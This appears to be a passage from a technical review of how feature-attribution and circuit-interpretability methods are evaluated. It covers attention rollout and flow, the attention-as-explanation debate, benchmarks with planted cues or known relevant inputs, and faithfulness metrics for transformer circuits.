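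Without the residual correction, multiplying W₂ by W₁ would give 0.4 and 0.6 at the top of "red", reversing the order. The correction assumes an equal split between attention and residual, but in a real network the vector that attention adds may be much larger or smaller than the activations it is added to. Neither method accounts for the content of that vector or the other computations in each layer. Abnar and Zuidema warn that they made many simplifying assumptions and that the results should be read cautiously. They also note that language models whose tokens can draw only on earlier ones need a further correction, because both methods would otherwise favour the start of the text.

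### The correlation test

Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with two sets of importance scores on 2,000 test sentences. Blank-out, a form of occlusion, replaces one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The other set consisted of input gradients. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

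where n is the number of tokens and dᵢ is the difference between token i's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated ones about 0. The figures below are averages for the summary token.

| Compared with | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
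| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gradients | Attention flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, both methods agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. Their advantage over raw attention is smaller when the comparison is with gradients. Agreement also varied a lot between sentences. For blank-out at layer 6, the standard deviation was 0.39 for raw attention and between 0.22 and 0.24 for the other two methods.

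Raw attention in layer 1 already has a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out scores. Each position in that layer still holds only its own word, so the weights refer to words. Reading off the summary token's first-layer weights would have matched blank-out about as well as running either new method through all six layers.

Rollout scores only 0.32 in layer 1, even though it has not yet multiplied any attention matrices. It has only halved the summary token's weights and added 0.5 to the weight the token gives itself, and this cannot change the order of the other tokens. The drop from 0.69 therefore seems to come from moving the summary token to the top of the ranking. In a ten-token input, moving the lowest-ranked token to the top reduces a perfect correlation to 0.45. With short sentences, the score can depend heavily on a single token, in this case one that isn't a word.

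The results were much weaker on a second task. Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with gradients on 100 film-review sentences, using a version of DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, that classifies sentiment. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow, and none reached 0.15 in any layer they reported. They saw a slight advantage for rollout and attention flow, but all three rankings had very little in common with the gradients.

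Abnar and Zuidema also changed individual words in a few sentences. In one sentence that the model got wrong, both methods gave high scores to a plural noun that was not the subject of the missing verb. Replacing that noun with a singular one flipped the model's answer. Someone judging the explanation by grammar would have rejected it, but it correctly identified a word that influenced the mistake. A few examples are not enough to tell how often this happens.

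### When the yardstick is another attribution method

Blank-out and gradients are themselves attribution methods, so a correlation of 0.70 shows that two such methods rank words similarly. Faults in the reference method also affect the correlation. For example, blank-out gives interchangeable words scores near zero, so a flow method that correctly traced them to the output would match it less closely. If the only aim were to match blank-out, no method could do better than blank-out itself, and flow methods would be useful only for saving computation.

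Agreement does not carry over from one comparison to the next either. Suppose a true ranking exists, blank-out's correlation with it is 0.7, and attention flow's correlation with blank-out is also 0.7. The lowest possible correlation between attention flow and the truth is then

0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02

so attention flow could be almost perfect or no better than chance. A second yardstick helps less than it seems to, because blank-out and gradients both change one token at a time. Abnar and Zuidema did not report how well the two agreed with each other, which would have shown how high a correlation to expect.

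Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, examined that question by comparing rollout and five established attribution methods with one another on DistilBERT, across five datasets. The five were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those for a reference input) and two approximations of SHAP. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Rollout's average agreement with the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27.

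The other methods agreed with each other no better than they did with rollout, so this result doesn't show that rollout in particular failed. Their average correlation was 0.11 once Neely and colleagues left out pairs that share an algorithm. Even the two approximations of SHAP, which are meant to estimate the same quantity, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. If agreement measured quality, at most one of these methods could be good. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement is the wrong test unless the correct ranking is known.

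Low correlations can also exaggerate how much explanations differ. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows heat maps of one sentence in which nearly every method highlights the word "technically", although the average correlation between them is 0.01. Kendall's τ counts the order of the unimportant words as much as the order of the important ones. Comparing only the top few words would help, but the right number varies by task and model. The 2022 paper recommends checking whether explanations match human intuition, which tests plausibility. The 2021 paper's advice to use separate diagnostic tests is better for testing fidelity.

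### The attention-as-explanation dispute

Neely and colleagues trace the use of agreement as a test to *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running state. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the states, and the classifier uses that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

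Attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients or with leave-one-out scores, which are another form of occlusion. Across tasks that included sentiment, medical diagnosis and question answering, the average Kendall correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out scores. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other, a comparison that Abnar and Zuidema's study does not include.

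Jain and Wallace then replaced the recurrent part with a simple layer that processes each word separately, and the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This supports the explanation Abnar and Zuidema later gave for transformers, that attention weights stop corresponding to individual words once the states they apply to mix information from several words.

For the other test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The alternative weights emphasized "was", and the model still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. As a partial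 exception, when the model detected diabetes in a patient's notes, changing the weights usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. They pointed out that a trained component of the network computes the attention weights, and that Jain and Wallace had substituted weights this component might never produce. Jain and Wallace had also searched separately for each text. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so a search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output, which makes finding an alternative unsurprising.

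Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. On two news datasets, fixing all the attention weights at the same value reduced the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by less than 0.01. Tests on such data reveal little about attention, because the model hardly depends on weighting words differently.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to match the original network's predictions while using different attention weights. This was harder than adjusting the weights one text at a time, but on film reviews one such network had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original, with very different attention. The result confirmed part of the claim they were criticising, and they advised caution to anyone looking for one true explanation in attention weights.

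For their main argument in favor of attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with weights from the original recurrent network, and only 0.700 with weights from the adversarial network. They concluded that ordinary training gives attention weights meaningful information about which words matter.

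The result shows that ordinary attention weights tend to fall on informative words. It is weaker evidence that those words drove the original network's prediction, because the score comes from a different network, as in remove-and-retrain tests. The adversarial weights are also the real attention weights of a network that classifies reviews well. They are a poor guide to individual words, probably because that network moves information between positions before applying attention.

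Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. If one wants a faithful explanation, Jain and Wallace's caution about attention in recurrent networks holds up, though their experiments do not show that attention is useless everywhere. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes two further results from 2019 that differ on how well attention explains predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing features with high gradients flipped decisions more easily than removing those with high attention. Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention explains predictions better in kinds of language task that the critics had not tested.

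### Relevance labels from outside the network

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark with relevance labels independent of the network. Blank-out scores and gradients come from the same model that rollout and attention flow are meant to explain.

Chefer and colleagues used labels from outside the model in their own tests. On 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, they turned each heat map into a rough outline and measured the share of pixels it classified correctly. Rollout scored 73.5 per cent, raw attention 67.8 per cent and their own method 79.7 per cent. In film reviews, they compared the highlighted words with passages that people had marked.

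Because such labels are independent of the network, comparing a map with them may measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful map will highlight the snow and score badly against an outline of the dog. Chefer and colleagues themselves note that it is unclear whether a heat map should cover the whole object or only the places that determine the label.

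Chefer and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the network's accuracy, in which rollout scored 20.1, raw attention 24.0 and their method 17.0 (lower is better). Despite the known problems with deletion scores, this test is more relevant to fidelity because it depends on what the network does. It does not supply the independent labels they asked for.

Their best argument against rollout does not need labels. The product of attention matrices contains nothing about the output, so rollout produces the same map whichever class one asks about. For a photograph of two different animals, it gives the same explanation for both labels. It also cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Chefer and colleagues replace each layer's matrix with

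Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

and multiply the layers as before. Here ∇A is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to the attention weights, R is a relevance score passed back from the output, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The resulting map can differ between classes.

### Flow methods in 2026

Current models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so part of an image may affect the answer indirectly, by influencing a word early in the reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared several ways of following such indirect routes on Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes images and text. Information-flow routes trace each token's contribution through the network's components. FlowTracer builds a flow network from attention weights, and FlashTrace follows influence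 back through a limited number of reasoning steps.

Their own method, VTRACE, adds up every route. It first builds a matrix Ŵ of direct contributions from each token to every later token. These depend on the attention weight and also on how closely the information delivered matches the change in the receiving token's activations. The total is

R = Ŵ + Ŵ² + Ŵ³ + … = (I − Ŵ)⁻¹ − I

where Ŵ² covers routes with one token in between, Ŵ³ those with two, and so on. If an image patch contributes 0.5 to a word, the word contributes 0.8 to the answer, and the patch contributes 0.1 to the answer directly, the total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

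Yuan and colleagues state that no ground-truth labels exist for this task, so they used insertion and deletion scores. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. The results on MMStar, a visual reasoning benchmark, are typical of tests that cover both image and text tokens.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| FlowTracer | 0.506 | 0.226 |
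| Information-flow routes | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| FlashTrace | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | 0.581 | 0.180 |

VTRACE came first on all six benchmarks, but the ranking of the older methods depended on which score was used. When the test altered only the image, rollout did worse than information-flow routes on deletion in all six benchmarks, but matched or beat them on insertion in four.

VTRACE also has a built-in advantage, because it balances image and text scores by hiding each input and measuring how much the likelihood of the response falls, which is close to what the evaluation measures. The advantage appears small, since removing this step lowered average insertion only from 0.610 to 0.602, while leaving out the indirect routes lowered it to 0.470.

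Yuan and colleagues also give an example in which the relevant part of an image is an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, and adding all the routes raised it to second. However, calling the cap the relevant evidence is a human judgement about the question, so the example mainly supports the method's plausibility.

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (April 2026), Kang, Han and colleagues instead trained a simple estimator to predict the results of ablation. They divided an image into regions and recorded how much attention each layer and head paid to each region while the model wrote a reasoning step. The estimator multiplies each of these numbers by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. To train it, they blocked the model's attention to random sets of regions and measured how much the probability of the text fell,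 using 32 sets for each of 2,000 examples.

On Qwen3-VL, the estimator's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with actual ablation effects, compared with 0.40 for averaged raw attention. A method that passes relevance backwards through the whole network reached 0.71 but took about 100 times as long. Random scores reached 0.31, although a random ranking should average zero, so something besides the correct order apparently raises the results. Raw attention was only slightly better than random scores, but the same attention weights predicted ablation effects much better once the estimator had learned which layers and heads to rely on.

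Some of this success depends on training the estimator on tasks similar to those it is tested on. An estimator trained on one type of task, such as mathematics, scored between 0.53 and 0.65 on the others, mostly below the 0.64 that plain gradients averaged. Training on a mixture of tasks restored the full score. Kang and colleagues also trained the estimator on the same kind of ablation effect they used to judge it. That is reasonable for a method meant as a fast substitute for ablation, but a high score cannot show whether blocking attention to a region accurately measures how much the model relied on it.

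## Tasks built so that the relevant input is known

Most of the tests described so far use an ordinary model, where nobody knows in advance which parts of the input matter. An evaluator can instead design a task in which only certain inputs are useful, train a model on it, and check whether an explanation finds those inputs. The evaluator then has privileged information, meaning knowledge that the explanation method lacks.

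### Random labels and a planted cue

Suppose a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays, and one source of images is a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner. The timestamp predicts cancer well, but the network may still rely on medical signs, so an explanation that ignores the timestamp could be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give a recipe that removes most of this doubt:

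1. Take a dataset with two classes, keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original images can then expect an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, it can only guess.
2. Plant a cue that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every image now labelled positive.
3. Train a network on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on unseen images altered in the same way. Anything clearly above max(r, 1 − r) must come from the cue. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95 per cent by guessing is below 10⁻⁴³.
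5. Compute the share of the attribution that falls in the region where the cue can appear:

Attr% = Σ over the region |sᵢ| / Σ over the whole image |sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. Zhou and colleagues expect a correct explanation to score close to 100 per cent. A map with the same value everywhere scores the percentage of the image that the region covers.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate similar bird species, each on images with one of five artefacts: a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. About 70 per cent of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers used these to test the plain gradient, a smoothed gradient, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which highlights the areas where a network's late layers respond to the chosen class. SHAP did best, but on average it placed only 69 per cent of its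 attribution in the altered regions, which covered 40 per cent of the image. No method came consistently close to 100 per cent.

The region counted as relevant has to include places where the cue is missing. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. An explanation that highlights that edge is then correct, so Zhou and colleagues count every place where any version of the cue could appear. The methods often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. LIME, for instance, covers parts of the image, which can hide a watermark but cannot add a missing one.

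The recipe does not guarantee that a faithful explanation will score 100 per cent. Random labels make the pixels outside the region useless on their own, but those pixels can still help a network recognise the cue. For example, a dark centre may be the planted artefact or part of a dark scene, and a network can better tell which by comparing the centre with its surroundings. A faithful explanation would then give the surroundings some credit, which would lower its score. This matters much less for the watermark, which is recognisable by itself.

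Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with an attention layer classified over 97 per cent of the reviews correctly. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label. Across 11 training runs, all with over 97 per cent accuracy, these informative articles received 15.9 per cent of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

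Attention weights poorly identified the words that mattered here. They may still show which positions the network used, since a position in a recurrent network does not correspond to a single word.

### Planting cues without destroying the task

With random labels, the network has nothing to learn except the cue. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps the original task and adds synthetic examples that make the dataset 20 per cent larger. Each is a copy of a real text with invented tokens inserted and a label that depends only on those tokens. The paper uses three kinds of cue: a single token, a token that counts only when another token is also present, and a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

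Two checks support the claim that the model uses the cue. On a test set made entirely of synthetic examples, a model trained on the mixed data should be almost perfect, and a model trained only on the original data should do no better than chance. Both held for all nine combinations of dataset and cue. The models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7 per cent, and those trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent.

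Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the cue's k tokens that appear among the explanation's top k. The results below are for BERT (a pretrained transformer) and an LSTM (a recurrent network) on film-review sentences.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
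| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Small choices within a method mattered just as much. The gradient for a token is a vector with one number for each dimension of the token's embedding. Scoring tokens by the length of this vector gave a precision of at least 0.87 on every BERT test, while scoring them by the average of its numbers, which lets positive and negative values cancel, gave at most 0.46.

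A precision of 0.50 on a two-token cue often means that the explanation found one of the tokens. The explanation could still be correct if the model used only that token. Every synthetic test example contains both tokens, so a model that ignored the context token would still pass the accuracy check. Bastings and colleagues made such a model less likely by also inserting single tokens into ordinary training texts without changing the labels. Other methods found both tokens much more often for the LSTM, which also suggests that the gradient method missed a token the LSTM used.

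Zhou and Shah later used planted cues to check explanations found by searching for the best deletion score. Other researchers plant whole behaviours in language models.

### Cutting regions off from the output

A common test puts four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and checks whether the attribution for one class falls in the photograph of that class. But the network processes the whole grid, so a dog in one corner can affect the score for another breed in the opposite corner. Evaluators can be more certain which input is relevant if they change the network itself.

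Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, solved this with a design called DiFull. They ran each photograph through the network's image-processing layers separately and gave each its own final classifier. The other three photographs then cannot affect the score, and any attribution they receive is wrong. The measure is

localisation = positive attribution in the target photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

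so an even map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

The test covered 11 methods and two networks trained on ImageNet. Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect, and occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It weights each learned pattern by gradients averaged over the whole grid, so it highlights every occurrence of a pattern even when only one affected the output. RISE, which scores pixels by covering the image with random masks, did poorly because pixels that share a mask with important ones also receive credit.

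The gradient methods succeeded almost automatically, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. On ordinary grids, the same methods spread positive attribution almost as much outside the target photograph as inside it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot judge attributions within the target photograph. A map that assigned attribution at random, but only there, would score 1, so the test can only show that a method is bad.

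### Birds with removable parts

Measuring the importance of features inside an object requires changing the object. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50 species of cartoon bird for *FunnyBirds*, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They can remove any part and render the scene again, so removing the beak produces a bird with no beak, not a bird with a grey patch over its beak. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the altered test images are in-distribution.

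One of their tests compares the attribution given to each part with the fall in the class score when that part is removed:

correctness = ½ + ½ρ

where ρ is the average rank correlation. Unrelated rankings therefore score 0.5. Other tests check whether an explanation finds enough parts to determine the species, leaves out irrelevant ones and changes when the evaluator asks about a different species. The overall score averages completeness, correctness and sensitivity to the chosen class.

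Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. BagNet had the highest overall score, 0.90. It classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, which makes its own heat map unusually direct. ProtoPNet, which explains a decision by pointing to similar patches in training images, scored 0.48, the lowest score that wasn't due to missing results. LIME scored about 0.3, but only because the evaluation gave it zero on two measures that did not apply to its output.

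The ranking of general-purpose methods depended on the network. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which scan an image for learned patterns, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

These averages hide weak results on correctness, the measure closest to fidelity. BagNet's correctness score of 0.76 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.52, and the best score, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to 0.58. The averages also exaggerate some differences. Attention rollout averaged 0.52 and the method of Chefer and colleagues 0.86, but rollout scored slightly higher on correctness, at 0.76 against 0.74. Its average was lower because it cannot produce a separate map for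 each class.

The birds used by Hesse and colleagues largely solve the problem of unnatural inputs, but the reference scores still share a weakness with occlusion because they come from removing one part at a time. If the beak and the tail each identify the species, removing either may change little. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

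### Questions with a known answer sentence

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) takes its reference explanations from existing question-answering datasets, which record where in a passage the answer appears. It turns question answering into a yes-or-no task, in which a model predicts whether the passage answers the question. When the model correctly predicts yes, the sentence containing the answer should be the most important one.

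One test used two models on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. With a question-answering model, the plain gradient picked the right sentence in 91.1 per cent of cases and a smoothed gradient in 91.3. Integrated gradients scored 85.9 per cent, LIME 69.9, SHAP 65.9 and random choice 25.4. LIME and SHAP used only 100 altered copies of each passage, because the usual 5,000 would have taken too long. LIME scored just 38.5 per cent with 10 copies, so the ranking partly reflects the limit on computing time.

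The proxy assumes that one sentence is enough to answer the question. Rychener and colleagues cite an analysis of the original SQuAD that found this true of 86.4 per cent of questions. They also tested their own reference labels by deleting text. Removing the answer sentence lowered the question-answering model's probability of "yes" by 0.70 on average, while removing everything else lowered it by 0.04.

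The labels seem less reliable for the other model, a classifier whose probabilities are nearly always 0 or 1. Its probability of "yes" fell by an average of 0.62 when the sentence with the answer was removed, so it still answered "yes" in roughly 38 per cent of passages. In those cases it probably had other evidence, and an explanation that pointed to other text may have been right. The plain gradient scored 74.7 per cent on this model, but the benchmark cannot show how much of the drop came from bad explanations and how much from bad labels.

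### Contributions calculated from a formula

An additive model computes its output as a sum of separate terms, such as

F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₁, x₃)

so anyone can read off what each term contributed to a prediction. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compared these contributions with the output of five methods: LIME, SHAP, a variant of SHAP for dependent features called SHAPR, partial dependence plots and MAPLE, another local linear method. They used 2,000 random formulas as well as models trained on real data. When a term combined several features, they added up the explanation's values for those features before comparing, so the test does not judge how a method divides credit within x₁ × x₂.

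The error measure on the trained models was cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of contributions have the same proportions. On an additive model of Boston house prices, the error was 0.001 for SHAP, 0.111 for SHAPR, 0.340 for partial dependence plots, 0.652 for MAPLE and 0.709 for LIME. On the random formulas, all the methods became less accurate as the features interacted more.

SHAP's lead is hard to interpret because a correction made before scoring helped it. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average prediction, so Carmichael and Scheirer added each term's true average contribution back to SHAP's values. Suppose two terms contribute 100 and 50 on average, and 103 and 49 to one particular prediction. A useless explanation that gave both terms zero would become (100, 50) after the correction, and its cosine distance from the true (103, 49) would be only about 0.0002.

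Some correction was necessary because a formula's contributions are not unique. For example, x₁ + x₂ and (x₁ + 5) + (x₂ − 5) are the same model with different terms. But LIME's contributions were not corrected for these constants in the same way, so part of its error may come from how the formula was written. A fairer comparison would subtract the average from every method's contributions and from the true ones.

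### The 2026 shapes benchmark

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (May 2026), Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues used planted objects to test the scores researchers use to compare explanations. They studied class activation maps, the family of heat maps that includes Grad-CAM. For their benchmark, they placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape could identify the label. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy.

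Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten attribution methods and measured how closely each map matched the shape's outline and interior. They then checked which label-free scores agreed with this measure. Average Drop, a popular score based on how much the network's confidence drops when it is given only the highlighted pixels, agreed least. A map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect result on it. Their own score, ARCC, agreed most. It combines a deletion test called ROAD with measures of how small and how stable the highlighted area is. On the FunnyBirds data, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

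The reference maps mark the whole shape as the input the network uses, but the corners may be enough to tell a filled square from a filled circle. If a network used only a quarter of the shape's pixels, a map that highlighted exactly those pixels would have a cosine similarity of √¼ = 0.5 to the full shape, while a less faithful map that highlighted the whole shape would score 1. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence against maps that highlight the background, but much weaker evidence about whether a map's detail inside the shape is right. Domeniconi and colleagues also note that their images lack the variety of natural scenes.

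### Correlated cues, natural cues and other models

According to DFKI, tests with reference explanations rely on the assumption that an accurate model makes its predictions for the intended reason. Zhou and colleagues found this assumption unsafe for an earlier dataset in which dogs and birds each appeared on their own kind of background, and the reference explanation was the background alone. A network they trained on these images could classify them accurately from the animal alone, the background alone or both, so they could not tell from its high accuracy which it normally used. Randomising the labels solves this problem because it removes the connection between the animal and the label.

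Planted cues are also easier to find than many natural ones. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible their artefacts were, for instance by changing a watermark's font size. SHAP gave the watermark more attribution as it grew, although the networks depended on it at every size. When Bastings and colleagues tested an LSTM on long film reviews, gradient × input found every single-token cue, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the cue needed a second token for context. A method's success with one obvious token is therefore weak evidence that it will find a subtle pattern, and developers most need help with the patterns they would not notice themselves.

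The rankings do not carry over well from one task to another either. SHAP came first on the bird photographs and the additive models but last among the real methods on QUACKIE. Zhou and colleagues suggest a sensible use for planted cues that does not need a universal ranking. Before explaining a model, its developers can train a similar one on their own data with a known cue and check whether their chosen method finds it. If the method misses the cue, they have good reason to distrust it on that kind of model. Finding the cue is less conclusive, because the real model may rely on something harder to find.

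### Boxes and highlights drawn by people

Many benchmarks use human annotations as the reference instead. In the pointing game, an explanation passes if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that someone drew around the object. Text benchmarks such as the one by DeYoung and colleagues use passages that people marked. The main advantage of these benchmarks over tasks built from cartoon birds or invented tokens is that they use natural photographs and ordinary prose.

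However, such labels measure plausibility, so a faithful explanation can score badly against them. Rao and colleagues point out that networks often use an object's surroundings, which count as irrelevant because they fall outside the bounding box. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a text classifier that relies on quirks of grammar no annotator would mark. A low score may therefore mean that the explanation has revealed an unexpected shortcut in the model.

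Scoring explanations against human labels also confuses the quality of the explanation with the quality of the model. Annotators mark evidence for the correct answer, and Rychener and colleagues note that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should not match that evidence. If an explanation method matched the annotations on every correct prediction and on no wrong one, raising the classifier's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent would raise the method's score from 80 to 90 per cent too. Evaluators can leave out the wrong predictions, but then each classifier is tested on a different set of examples. Leaving them out also doesn't help when the model reaches a correct answer for an unexpected reason, such as detecting a cancer from the timestamp on an X-ray.

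## Networks with a known circuit

A planted cue shows which part of the input a network relies on, but not what the network does with that part. Research on circuits tries to explain that too. Researchers can check a proposed circuit directly only if they already know the network's circuit. For most networks they don't, so they test how well the proposed circuit works on its own.

### How a circuit is scored

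A transformer's main components are its attention heads and its MLPs, the blocks in each layer that process every token separately. Each component adds its output to the activations that all later components take as input. The network is therefore a graph in which each component connects to every later one, and a circuit is a subset of these components and connections.

The best-studied behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the language model GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which components do this, and many later studies use their circuit as a test case.

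To score a circuit, an evaluator runs the model on a prompt, leaves the circuit's connections alone and replaces the signals on all the others. The replacement value can be zero, the average signal over many prompts, or the signal from one other prompt, which researchers call resampling. The components in the circuit still compute as usual, though some of their inputs have changed. The evaluator then compares the output with that of the full model, often using the KL divergence:

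KL = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the probability that the full model gives to the next token y, and q(y) is the probability that the circuit gives it. The divergence is zero when p and q agree on every token. If the full model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. Evaluators average this over many prompts.

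The replacement value partly determines what the circuit has to do. In the flower example, the other prompt might be "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Signals from that prompt still indicate that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. If the signals are replaced with zeros, the circuit also has to produce the information that a name comes next, and its components receive inputs unlike those they normally receive.

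Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that evaluators make for every such score: the replacement value, how finely to divide the network, whether to replace a component's whole output or a single connection, which token positions to change, whether to remove signals from a normal run or restore them to an altered one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to the rest of the network. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

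Miller and colleagues found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the testing method often altered a circuit's fidelity score a lot. For example, if an evaluator runs the model on the altered prompt and restores the original signals inside the circuit, the restored information can spread along connections outside the circuit. This cannot happen if the evaluator blocks those connections. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing whole components. Because a score depends on both the circuit and the testing method, scores from different studies are hard to compare.

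### Programs compiled into weights

Researchers can get a reference circuit by building one. Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues, converts a short program into the weights of a working transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language for describing what transformers can compute. Such a program might compute, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that were the letter x. Tracr assigns each step of the program to particular components, so researchers know for certain which components carry it out.

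However, the resulting networks are very unusual. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that they use only a small part of their activations for the task. They also lack superposition, the storage of several features in the same activations, which many researchers believe is common in trained networks. An explanation method could do well on such a network by listing the nonzero components. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the activations to make the networks more realistic, but the unused components stayed at zero.

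### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to follow a given program. They started from an existing method, interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable in the program to certain components of the network. Training then runs both on a base input b, replaces the variable with the value it has on a source input s, makes the matching replacement in the network, and penalises any difference in output:

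matching loss = Σ Loss( program on b with V from s, network on b with V's components from s )

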